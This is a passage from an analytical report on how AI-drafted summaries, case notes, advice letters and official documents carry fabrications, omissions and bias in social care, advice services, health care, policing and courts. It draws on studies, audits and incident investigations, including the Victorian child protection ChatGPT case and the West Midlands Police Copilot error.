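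If the same thing happens in casework, a social worker who deletes the suggestion "she manages well at home" might still think the client needs less help. Nobody appears to have tested this. A social worker who has just visited a client has better evidence than a member of the public writing about the death penalty, and may be harder to sway.

The researchers biased these assistants deliberately, but ordinary editing can change a text's meaning too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. People revising the same essays made smaller and more varied changes, while the LLMs tended to shift essays in the same direction. In a separate experiment, heavy LLM use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. *AI tools can quietly shift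 your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which AI editing moved social media posts towards one side of a debate despite instructions to keep the meaning. If a social worker writes that a client is unsafe at home, the edited text needs to keep that judgement.

### Summaries of product reviews

Few studies measure how a summary's tone changes readers' decisions, and one of the clearest results comes from a study of shopping. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university reports this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

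The researchers chose summaries that had changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive, so the gap shows what a badly distorted summary can do. Most summaries were not this distorted, and the models tested, mostly small or old, changed the tone in 26.5% of cases. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. About 6% of summaries also gave too much weight to the beginning of the text. A summary of a case record with this fault could leave out a recent fall described in the last paragraph.

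Unlike these shoppers, caseworkers can usually open the full record or ask the client, and they have a professional duty to get the decision right, which should protect clients. The experiment is more relevant to a manager who sorts a queue of referrals by reading only the summaries, because that manager, like the shoppers, has no other information to set against the summary's tone. Even then, the 32-point gap can't serve as an estimate of the harm, because choosing a radio is too different from assessing someone's need for care.

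### Bias in human decisions

People made biased decisions long before AI. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 American study in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more calls from employers than similar CVs with Black-sounding names. If staff are more biased than the tool, using it could make decisions fairer.

One field study supports this. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites research by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening with a simple language model cut the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two-thirds, compared with screening by human recruiters. The Joint Research Centre's fair AI also removed the professionals' preference for women. Wilson's participants, by contrast, chose evenly between racial groups when they worked alone, and the biased AI made their choices less fair. They may have been more careful about race in an experiment than at work,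 but the comparison shows that an organisation has to measure its staff's bias as well as the tool's.

That comparison is missing for care records. Rickman did not ask social workers to summarise the same records, so their gap might have been smaller or larger than Gemma's. Swapping the sex also hides any bias in the original notes. If a social worker played down a woman's pain, the male copy of her record would contain the same understatement. A faithful summary would repeat it, and the test would not detect the bias. A fairer comparison would be to give social workers one version of each record, chosen at random, and measure the differences between their summaries of men and women in the same way.

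A biased model can do more damage than a biased manager because it may summarise the records of every client in an authority, and its errors all tend in the same direction. But a model is also easier to replace and to test, because it can be asked to assess the same person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, while a manager would notice the repetition. Rickman ran this test on four models using the records of 617 people, and found that for these records, choosing Llama 3 over Gemma would have avoided the measurable bias.

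## What is seen when advice and care services use these tools

Social workers and advisers who use AI at work generally like it. Many say it saves them time, and some describe serious mistakes they caught before a note reached the official record. Nobody knows how many mistakes they missed, because their services have mostly measured hours saved and staff satisfaction.

### Time saved in social work

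In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, carried out 39 interviews about AI transcription tools, mostly with social workers. The study covered 17 councils in England and Scotland. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), by the Institute's associate director, summarises the results. Oliver Bruff, who co-wrote the study, explained them in more detail at a webinar for people working in children's care (CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*).

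Most of the people interviewed said the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few could work roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Social workers felt more present in meetings when they didn't have to type, and one used the time she saved to message children about everyday things such as their day at school. According to Parker, social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, so even a modest saving could matter a great deal to families.

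Councils' own pilots tend to report large time savings. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a 20-person pilot of Magic Notes said they saved around 11 hours a week. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told a webinar that staff in his council's pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average. The Ministry of Justice reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time for probation officers in England and Wales.

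Such figures are useful only if they allow for the time spent checking and correcting the notes. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an evaluation of Magic Notes with 91 staff in three English councils in 2024. Staff found inaccuracies and assumptions in the summaries, and correcting them sometimes took a long time. Some of the social workers Bruff's team interviewed checked so thoroughly that they saved no time.

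### Mistakes that social workers caught

Even the most enthusiastic users in the Institute's study had seen errors. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) recounts that one social worker asked a tool for a summary and found that it "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had never mentioned suicide. The social worker removed the statement before the note went onto the council's system. If it had stayed, the next person to read the file might have treated the client as a suicide risk.

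Someone who was in the room can catch this kind of fabrication fairly easily, because it is alarming and they know nobody said it. Another of Bruff's examples is harder to catch. A note about a child mentioned details such as the weather or a family's pets, when the social worker wanted it to record that the parents were having intense arguments that distressed the child. Every sentence in such a note could be true, and a manager reading it later would have no reason to suspect that the most important part of the conversation was missing or buried.

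Social workers also found misspelled names and the names of the wrong people. One described the language her tool used about children as "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that works on social care law, says, based on its reading of the Institute's report, that the tools made mistakes with accents and dialects. If so, a council could be producing less accurate records for some clients than for others without knowing it.

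These anecdotes show that serious fabrications have appeared in drafts about real clients, and that a social worker who remembers the conversation can catch them. The 39 interviews can't establish how often each kind of error happens.

### Two minutes or line by line

Some social workers told the Institute that they spent about two minutes checking a note for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system. Others checked it line by line against what a child had told them. According to CASCAIDr's summary, some staff spent an hour on this.

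If finding an error takes five minutes on average, as in the invented example of the debt letters, the formula for checking time implies that a two-minute read would find about a third of errors and an hour would find practically all of them. Nobody has measured the average for social work notes, which probably varies with the length of the meeting. But few people could spend an hour on every note. The Ministry of Justice quotes a probation officer who had ten appointments in one day and finished all the notes before leaving at 8pm. Checking those notes would take 20 minutes at two minutes each, but at an hour each it would take longer than the working day.

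Nobody in the study said that errors had got into their own records, but several were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. Some of the people interviewed had probably missed errors too, although they may have been more careful than their colleagues. People can't report an error they didn't notice, so interviews and surveys will pick up a larger share of the errors that were caught than of those that were missed.

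Councils also had different rules on when staff could use the tools. Some banned them for statutory work (assessments and decisions required by law), while others allowed them if the social worker reviewed the result. Some police forces banned them in joint meetings with social workers and children. Parker adds that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias, so the differences in rules can't be based on evidence about which uses are safe.

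### Who is responsible for a wrong note

Social workers in the study accepted full responsibility for checking and correcting what the AI wrote, consistent with their professional duty to keep accurate records. The tools' developers also relied on human sign-off. But Bruff says it is unclear who would be accountable if a missed error led to a wrong decision about someone's care. It could be the social worker, the council, the supplier or the company that built the underlying model. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, reports the Institute's warning that staff could face "professional or legal repercussions".

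It seems reasonable to hold social workers responsible for a false statement about suicide, because they could have caught it. It is less reasonable to hold them responsible for the low-level gender bias that Rickman found in some models' summaries, because nobody can detect it from a single note. Parker makes a similar point and argues that councils should protect the time staff save for checking. If managers give them more cases instead, careful checking is likely to be one of the first things staff drop.

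Morgan said that Dumfries and Galloway did not introduce the tool to cut costs or increase caseloads. Social workers there must edit every note, and their managers also check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI produced them. This may improve the language, but it could also remove a useful warning that AI was involved. The Institute wants people who rely on AI-assisted records for decisions to be able to identify them more easily.

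Family courts also rely on social workers' records. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that the tools are already "impacting the integrity of written documents". A judge may read a record months after the conversation, when the social worker no longer remembers exactly what the child said.

### Caddy's answers for Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, uses AI in a different way. Its advisers answer questions about benefits, debt, housing and other problems, and often need to look up a rule while a client waits. Caddy, which Citizens Advice developed with the UK government's AI team, looks it up for them. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), from the umbrella body for Scottish charities, sets out the process:

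1. The client explains the problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the chat software they already use.
3. Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources, such as GOV.UK and AdviserNet, the charity's own guidance.
4. A supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser sees it.
5. The adviser uses the approved answer to help the client.

The client never deals directly with Caddy, the AI tool, and both a supervisor and an adviser could stop a wrong answer. In the initial results of a randomised trial, 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to go to advisers without revision. That would considerably help a busy supervisor, who could approve those answers and concentrate on the rest.

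The 80% figure doesn't show how many answers were right, because supervisors may have approved some wrong ones. Suppose Caddy gives 100 answers, and supervisors approve 80 and correct real errors in the other 20. If they catch four in five of the wrong answers, 25 were wrong to begin with, including five of the 80 they approved. If they catch only one in three, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did with faulty replies to patients, 60 were wrong, including half of those they approved. Supervisors who know the rules and have the sources to hand should do much better than one in three, but the 80% figure is compatible with either result.

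The supervisor also sees only the question and the answer, not the client. If the adviser forgets to mention that the client is disabled, Caddy may describe a real rule that doesn't apply to the client, and the supervisor could approve it in good faith. According to Stanford Law School's account of the project, vague or incomplete questions led to poorer answers, and Caddy's sources did not always cover specialised welfare and debt cases. Training advisers to ask better questions, or letting Caddy ask a question back, could bring out the missing detail before anyone relies on the answer.

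Some advisers found it frustrating to wait for a supervisor to approve Caddy's answers, and the team is considering letting experienced advisers approve them in low-risk cases. This would save time, and the adviser knows the client's circumstances better than the supervisor. But advisers tend to ask Caddy about rules they are unsure of, so they may be poorly placed to spot a wrong answer. They would also have to revise answers themselves, as supervisors now do for one in five.

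### More than 500 letters at National Debtline

In two pilots for National Debtline, advisers rated AI-drafted letters about calls they had taken themselves, so they could judge whether each letter matched the conversation. Money Advice Trust reports that the advisers rated over 45% of the letters as ready to send without changes and a further 47% as needing less than two to three minutes of editing. These ratings do not show how many letters were sent to clients.

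The detailed results in Money Advice Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) are less reassuring than the headline result. Twenty advisers took part in each pilot, and the charity refined the model between pilots.

| Advisers' verdict on the letter | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not correctly repeat the advice given | 27.2% | 18.9% |
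| Left out something it should have covered | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Included something it should not have | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Had wording that might be wrong or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| Had none of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

In the second pilot, nearly one letter in five misreported the advice it was meant to record. Yet advisers rated only 7.3% of letters unsuitable even after a quick edit. Many letters in the 47% group must therefore have contained wrong advice that an adviser could correct in a couple of minutes. If the adviser misses the error, such a letter could do as much harm as one that needed rewriting.

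The two or three minutes cover only amending the letter. An adviser first has to read every letter and compare it with the call to find out whether it needs amending. With the invented costs from the earlier debt letter example, a tool that gets 18.9% of letters wrong would justify about 15 minutes of checking per letter.

The refinements reduced wrong advice and unwanted content, but omissions stayed at 13.2%. The match could be a coincidence, since the two pilots used different letters. The figure may also be too low, since omissions are easy to overlook.

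An adviser who passes a letter unchanged has taken the call, read the letter and seen nothing wrong with it. This is better evidence of accuracy than a manager's approval, but it is not proof. The advisers in the pilots also had to say whether the advice in each letter was correct and whether anything was missing, which probably made them check more carefully than they would when approving one letter after another in routine work. Money Advice Trust concludes that staff must always review the letters, and it is still deciding how much human oversight to require and how good the letters need to be.

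### Office staff using Copilot

Large office trials have relied even more on what staff say about their own work. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave 3,549 staff a licensed version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), set out to measure efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work, using a survey of Copilot users, a comparison survey, statistical analysis and interviews.

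The comparison makes this design stronger than that of most council pilots, which have no control group. But the user survey received 1,716 responses, fewer than half the number of people in the trial, and those who answered may have been keener on Copilot than those who did not. Surveys and interviews can record whether people say they check Copilot's text, but not how many errors they miss.

Records of what staff did with drafts are more informative than satisfaction surveys. The Dartmouth analysis of patient-portal conversations, for example, suggested that AI drafts might increase the editing that primary care staff have to do, which a survey could easily miss. But an edited message can still contain a serious error, as several did in Biro's experiment.

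### Error rates in clinical notes

Health care has better error figures than social work or advice, because clinicians have compared AI notes with transcripts sentence by sentence. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the most widely quoted rates, 1.47% for fabrications and 3.45% for omissions. The researchers used GPT-4 to write notes under 18 set-ups, and clinicians marked the errors. TORTUS, a company that sells an AI transcription tool, presents the study as its own work.

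The first percentage is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, but the second must be a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, because an omitted sentence doesn't appear in the note. According to TORTUS, 43% of the errors counted in the first percentage were wholly invented, and 30% were negations, in which the note reverses what someone said. Wholly invented sentences were therefore about 0.6% of the sentences in the notes.

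A rate per sentence can make a tool seem safer than it is. If errors were spread at random, an error rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one error in 36% of 30-sentence notes. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected, but some would contain more than one error. Counting only wholly invented sentences would lower the 36% to 17%, which is closer to the 11.5% of notes in which the Californian doctors found a fabrication.

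A clinician who writes ten notes a day for 220 days a year writes 2,200 notes. If each note has 30 sentences and the published error rates hold, the AI's drafts for that year would contain the following errors.

| Type of error | Published rate | Number in a year's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences the conversation does not support (Asgari and colleagues) | 1.47% of note sentences | 970 sentences |
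| Sentences wrongly left out (Asgari and colleagues) | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 8,700 sentences |
| Notes with a fabrication (Californian pilot) | 11.5% of notes | 250 notes |
| Notes with an omission (Californian pilot) | 18% of notes | 400 notes |
| Notes with an error that could cause serious harm (Californian pilot) | 5.3% of notes | 117 notes |

The 8,700 missing sentences come to about four per note, and many would make no difference to the patient's care. The 117 potentially harmful notes matter more. About 12 of these a year would stay in the records uncorrected if the clinician caught nine in ten, and about 78 if the clinician missed two-thirds, as Biro's doctors did. The Californian doctors found these errors when researchers asked them to assess the notes, but a busy doctor signing the last note of the day might not look as closely.

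All these rates come from models that are now old, and they also depend on how the tool is set up. Asgari and colleagues changed the instructions and the way the system worked, and this reduced major errors below the rates earlier research had reported for notes written by people. A current tool might produce far fewer errors than the table suggests. Even if it made only a tenth as many serious errors, it would still draft about 12 potentially harmful notes a year for each clinician, or nearly 6,000 for an organisation with 500 clinicians. Staff may also catch a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer.

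### Ontario's audit of 20 tools

In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised how the Canadian province had chosen AI transcription tools for doctors. Evaluators had tested the tools on two simulated consultations during procurement, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The auditor reviewed the results for the 20 suppliers the province later approved.

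Nine of the 20 tools made up information and added steps to the patient's treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). A wrong drug name is especially dangerous because it looks normal in a clinical note.

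These percentages are shares of tools, so they don't mean that 60% of prescriptions in Ontario's records are wrong. If every tool wrote up both consultations, at least 12 of the 40 notes named the wrong drug. That is alarming, but two consultations are too few to estimate how a tool performs in daily use, especially if the evaluators chose drug names that are easy to mishear.

The tests show that official approval is weak evidence of accuracy. The province approved tools that had made serious mistakes in its own evaluation. Eleven of the 20 suppliers had submitted no independent audit reports or security certification, and five had not provided the required risk and privacy assessments. A clinic buying from the approved list could easily have assumed that someone had ruled out such problems.

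Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, and the auditor recommended building this step into the software. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing (CP24, 2026). But a doctor may prescribe the right drug and still sign a note that names the wrong one, and the next doctor to see the patient could then rely on that note.

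### Escaped errors and the views of clients

Bruff says it is difficult to know how often AI errors occur in care records, because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save. Some councils have done thorough evaluations that included people with experience of care, while others wanted to but could not afford it. Councils often buy these tools because they are short of money and staff, so they have a strong reason to show a saving and few resources to evaluate anything else.

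A basic audit would take little staff time compared with the savings that councils report. A council could take 300 notes that social workers had already checked and filed, and have someone else compare each with its recording. If about 5% contained a significant error, the sample would estimate that rate to within about two and a half percentage points. At 20 minutes a note, the work would take 100 hours. By Somerset's figures, 20 staff would save at least that much in a week, even if all of them were office support staff, who reported saving five hours each. Long meetings would take longer to check, and clients would need to agree to the use of their recordings.

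The audit should include notes that staff wrote without AI, which also contain errors. Without that comparison, a council that finds errors in 5% of its AI-assisted notes can't tell whether the tool has made its records worse. Parker suggests that AI notes may be as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better, and Morgan believes that his council's records have become more detailed and accurate. Both may be right, because a social worker who writes up a visit from memory two days later could easily forget something a recording would have captured.

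Clients could also point out errors, particularly omissions, because they know what they said, but few studies have asked them. *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, from the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, describes a 2026 review by Seuren, Williams and Cresswell. They found that patients' experiences get little attention in work on AI scribes, and they warn that patients' stories may be lost, which could further disadvantage people who already struggle to be heard.

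*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England, who might themselves be assessed with these tools. Each carer saw one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third also used an AI summary but did not mention a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when no check was mentioned. When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the process higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

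Carers' support therefore depended heavily on someone checking the summary. The scenario didn't specify how long the check took or whether it worked. The carers were also judging an imaginary assessment rather than a record about their own family. They might have been less satisfied if they had known the check could be a two-minute skim. Money Advice Trust plans to test whether its new letters lead to better outcomes for clients. A client might still rate a clear letter highly when it gives the wrong court date, so the test will also need to check whether the letters are accurate.

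## Documented failures in public bodies, firms and courts

Few organisations audit AI-assisted documents after sending them, so most known errors in sent documents were found by chance. In the cases below, someone with authority approved the document or passed it on, and the person who found the error usually worked elsewhere.

### A doll in a child protection report

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT while writing a report about a young child for the Children's Court. The parents were facing charges for sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders. The report was meant to assess the risks to the child and the parents' ability to provide a safe home, so that the court could decide on long-term protection.

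*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024 by Victoria's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), describes the worker's report. The worker's report stated that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the family's strengths because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also referred to sexual violence as "alleged misconduct" and praised the adults' care and support. The department responsible for child protection told OVIC that this wording played down the danger, which could have led staff to do too little to protect the child.

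The doll was real, so ChatGPT's error was a distortion rather than a fabrication. Toys are a good sign in most families, and the output probably reflected that association rather than this toy's connection to the father's behaviour. Anyone who checked only whether the child had a doll would have missed the error.

### Who missed the error and who caught it

The worker told the department that they checked ChatGPT's text and changed it where necessary. Their team manager reviewed and approved the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed strange language and a poor risk assessment. The lawyer suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT and reported the concern. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submit a new one.

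The manager signed off the report without catching the error. The report contained two contradictory descriptions of the doll, so the manager could reasonably have spotted the problem by reading it in full, even without knowing the family.

The lawyer noticed the problem partly because the report was badly written. It mixed overly sophisticated language with American spelling, and some sentences made no sense. A current model would be less likely to misread the doll, but it would also write more natural Australian English. If it did make a similar mistake, a lawyer skimming the report would have fewer reasons to look closer.

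### Other reports by the same team

The worker said they used ChatGPT to save time and make their work look more professional. They admitted using it for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports. Colleagues had known about this for three or four months, possibly longer, and the worker had shown some of them how to do it.

The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in documents from 100 of them. One passage referred to "genuine care and unwavering dedication", and another described a dirty house in oddly literary detail, including the pizza boxes and the musty smell.

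One in eight is an unreliable estimate of how often the unit used ChatGPT. The reviewers were also looking for poor practice in general, and they found it hard to tell whether AI or a careless worker had produced a bad paragraph. They sometimes disagreed about the same document. Some of the 100 cases may have involved no AI, and the reviewers could have missed well-edited AI text in others. The figure is also not an error rate, since a document can show signs of ChatGPT and still be accurate. The reviewers judged that none of the other flagged cases had the same potential to affect the assessment of risk to a child, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine examples.

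Nearly 900 of the department's about 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website on work devices in the second half of 2023. The logs didn't show what anyone had typed or what ChatGPT had answered. In April 2024, the department emailed these employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. People may have been reluctant to describe using a tool that had just caused a serious incident, so asking them was a poor way to find out how much AI text was reaching clients' files.

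### The regulator's findings

Victorian privacy law requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, complete and up to date, and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both duties. It breached the duty to protect against disclosure because anything typed into the public version of ChatGPT went to OpenAI, the company that runs it.

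The worker denied entering names or other personal information. OVIC concluded that they probably had, partly because colleagues described seeing client names entered into the tool and because names appeared throughout the passages that looked like ChatGPT's work. Otherwise, the worker would have had to remove every name and put them all back afterwards, which seemed unlikely for someone who was trying to save time and had missed the contradiction about the doll.

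OVIC found fault with what the worker did and also held the department responsible. The department had general policies on technology, privacy and human rights, but none covered whether or how staff should use ChatGPT. It had explained some of the risks to managers and left them to tell their teams. In October 2023, about a month after the worker used ChatGPT for the report, the department issued guidance in which it warned against using such tools for child protection queries but also told staff to weigh the risks and benefits themselves.

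OVIC and the department both said the faulty report did not change any decision about the child. The child was already in someone else's care, and the lawyer caught the problem early. But the parents and the carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that their information had been disclosed. The department's senior staff also had to review 796 cases, which probably took far more time than ChatGPT had saved the worker.

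The department accepted both breaches but called the case an isolated incident. Its formal response also said that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC rejected this because a court report about a child at risk is sensitive work. The claim that the incident was isolated is also hard to defend, because the department's own review found 100 suspect cases and it could not tell from its logs what staff had done with ChatGPT.

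### What happened to the ban

OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were too great for guidance alone. It ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools for work. The department had to block 15 of them by 5 November 2024, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly. It also had to prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot and keep looking for new tools to block. The order did not cover AI features built into ordinary search engines.

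The department had to keep the block in place until 5 November 2026, but could ask for an earlier change if it had strong evidence that its safeguards or the technology had improved. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) repeats the requirement without mentioning any change, and OVIC's web page about the case showed none in August 2026. Unless OVIC has extended or replaced the order, the legal requirement has now expired.

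The duties to keep information accurate and secure still applied. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) says that some high-risk functions or business units may be unsuitable for generative AI. It also calls for a separate privacy assessment for each use of a tool, so the department would find it difficult to switch on Copilot for everyone at once.

It is unclear how much the ban improved child protection reports. OVIC required four progress reports on whether its measures were working, but these concerned access to the tools, not the accuracy of what staff wrote. A block on work devices can't stop someone from using a personal phone. The unit's wider problems with risk assessments would also have continued without ChatGPT, although the ban removed one way to make a thin assessment look thorough.

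*How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), by the Transparency Project, a charity that explains family courts to the public, points out that councils in England may not keep the audio behind an AI-transcribed note. A social worker who gives evidence months later may then have no way to check the note's accuracy, whereas the doll error was visible in the report itself.

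### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England recommended barring away fans from Aston Villa's home match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force warned of disorder and cited trouble at Maccabi's earlier matches, including one against West Ham United that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi* reports that Microsoft's Copilot generated the false reference to that match.

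Several people had a chance to stop the error. According to Craig Guildford, then chief constable, an officer first searched the police's football intelligence systems for previous matches and found nothing. This was a warning, since trouble serious enough to support a ban should have left some trace there. Guildford told MPs that the officer then "basically Googled" it. The false match went into intelligence material that supported the force's case for a ban. Commanders decided to recommend the ban, and Birmingham's safety advisory group, which brings together the bodies responsible for safety at such events, agreed to it.

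Checking the match would have taken a few minutes, because football clubs' past fixtures are public. But each person who received the material may have assumed that the previous one had checked it. Once the match appeared in a police document, it looked like police intelligence, and readers had no reason to suspect that it came from a chatbot. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they check whether the argument makes sense but not the source.

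The force's explanation of the error was also wrong. For months, it blamed faulty "social media scraping" or mistakes in an online search. Guildford appeared before the House of Commons home affairs committee in December and again on 6 January 2026, when he said, "We do not use AI." About a week later, he wrote to tell the committee that Copilot had produced the false match. He said he had only recently found out and had not meant to mislead MPs.

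He may well have believed what he told them. Staff can use Copilot like a search engine without thinking of it as AI. As in Victoria, the head of the organisation did not know how its staff were producing documents. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer quoted in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026), similarly says that search engines and browser plug-ins can bring AI into organisations unnoticed.

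### Confirmation bias and the police recommendation

The invented match was not the main reason for the ban. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the decision and found that it rested on two spoken briefings, on 7 and 16 October. He judged the briefings "not materially inaccurate", apart from one discrepancy. The inaccurate statements were in a letter and a report that the force gave the safety advisory group on 10 and 24 October. Anything that appeared only in the 24 October document came too late to influence the original recommendation, but could still help to defend it afterwards.

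Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which favoured information that fitted what it already believed. The documents also exaggerated the behaviour of Maccabi fans at a match in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, the force claimed that as many as 5,000 officers had been needed there, which Dutch authorities disputed. Neither Computing nor Jacques traces these exaggerations to AI. A better chatbot would have kept the West Ham match out of the documents, but it would not have corrected the force's one-sided reading of the evidence.

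Confirmation bias also helps explain why nobody questioned the match. In most of the experiments described earlier, people had no stake in the result. Here, Copilot's answer supported a case the force was already making. If it had invented a peaceful match between the two clubs, someone might have been more inclined to check.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called the episode a "failure of leadership" and said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who retired within days. The force apologised to the people and communities affected and promised immediate action on the inspectorate's findings, which included poor record keeping and a failure to consult the local Jewish community early enough. Cooke's team was already carrying out a wider inspection of how police forces advise safety groups. That inspection may do more to prevent a repeat than a ban on Copilot, since it covers how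 forces gather and present all their evidence.

### Invented sources in official and consultants' reports

The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on an IT system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's reviewers should have caught these errors, and the department could have checked the references before publication. Instead, Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

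Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge was less satisfied, because the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. A real reference added afterwards can make a claim look better supported even if the writer never used it. KPMG, another of the largest firms, has also withdrawn a report that contained invented sources.

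In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for its schools that called for the ethical use of AI. Journalists at CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, found at least 15 citations in the plan to sources that did not seem to exist. One was a film that appears in a university's citation guide as a made-up example. The province acknowledged possible citation errors but did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The style of the errors makes AI a likely cause, although a person could also have copied the example from the guide.

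The organisations in these cases lost money or were embarrassed, but there is little evidence of harm to anyone who relied on the reports. A claim with an invented reference may still be true, but the invented reference shows that nobody checked the source before publication, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the document. An advice agency could do more harm by giving a wrong benefit rate with a real reference than by giving a correct rate with an invented one.

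### Fabricated citations in courts

Courts produce the largest public record of AI fabrications. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It contained more than 500 cases by early November 2025 and was growing by several a day. Even at two a day, the total would have passed 1,200 by December 2026. *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026) describes AI misuse as a regular feature of Australian courtrooms and the disciplinary investigations that follow. Some courts now warn lawyers of penalties for citing unverified AI output, according to *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* (Carolino, 2026).

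Many of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves and may not have known how to look up a judgment, but lawyers know how and have a duty to do so. Judges and their staff should provide another check, but errors have also got into court orders. Three cases from the summer of 2025 show different ways this happened.

| | Federal court, New Jersey | Federal court, Mississippi | State court, Georgia |
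|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Shareholders' claim against a drug company | Limits on diversity programmes in schools | Request to reopen a divorce |
| Errors in the order | Made-up quotations and misreported rulings | Wrong parties and a misquoted state law | Two invented cases |
| Who drafted it | An intern used ChatGPT for research | A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool | The husband's lawyer, probably with AI |
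| Who noticed | A lawyer for the company | The state's lawyers | The wife, on appeal |
| What happened | The judge withdrew the order | The judge replaced the order | An appeal court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 |

The two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked whether AI was involved. Both said the orders had gone out before their offices' usual review. Neals's intern had also broken an office rule against using AI. Neals has since put his AI policy in writing, and Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, with copies of the cited cases attached.

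These explanations suggest that the existing checks would have worked if staff had carried them out. That is plausible for an invented quotation, which a clerk can compare with the original judgment. But the judges were explaining their own mistakes, and nobody can test whether their staff would have caught the errors. A check that staff can accidentally skip also offers little protection when they are busy.

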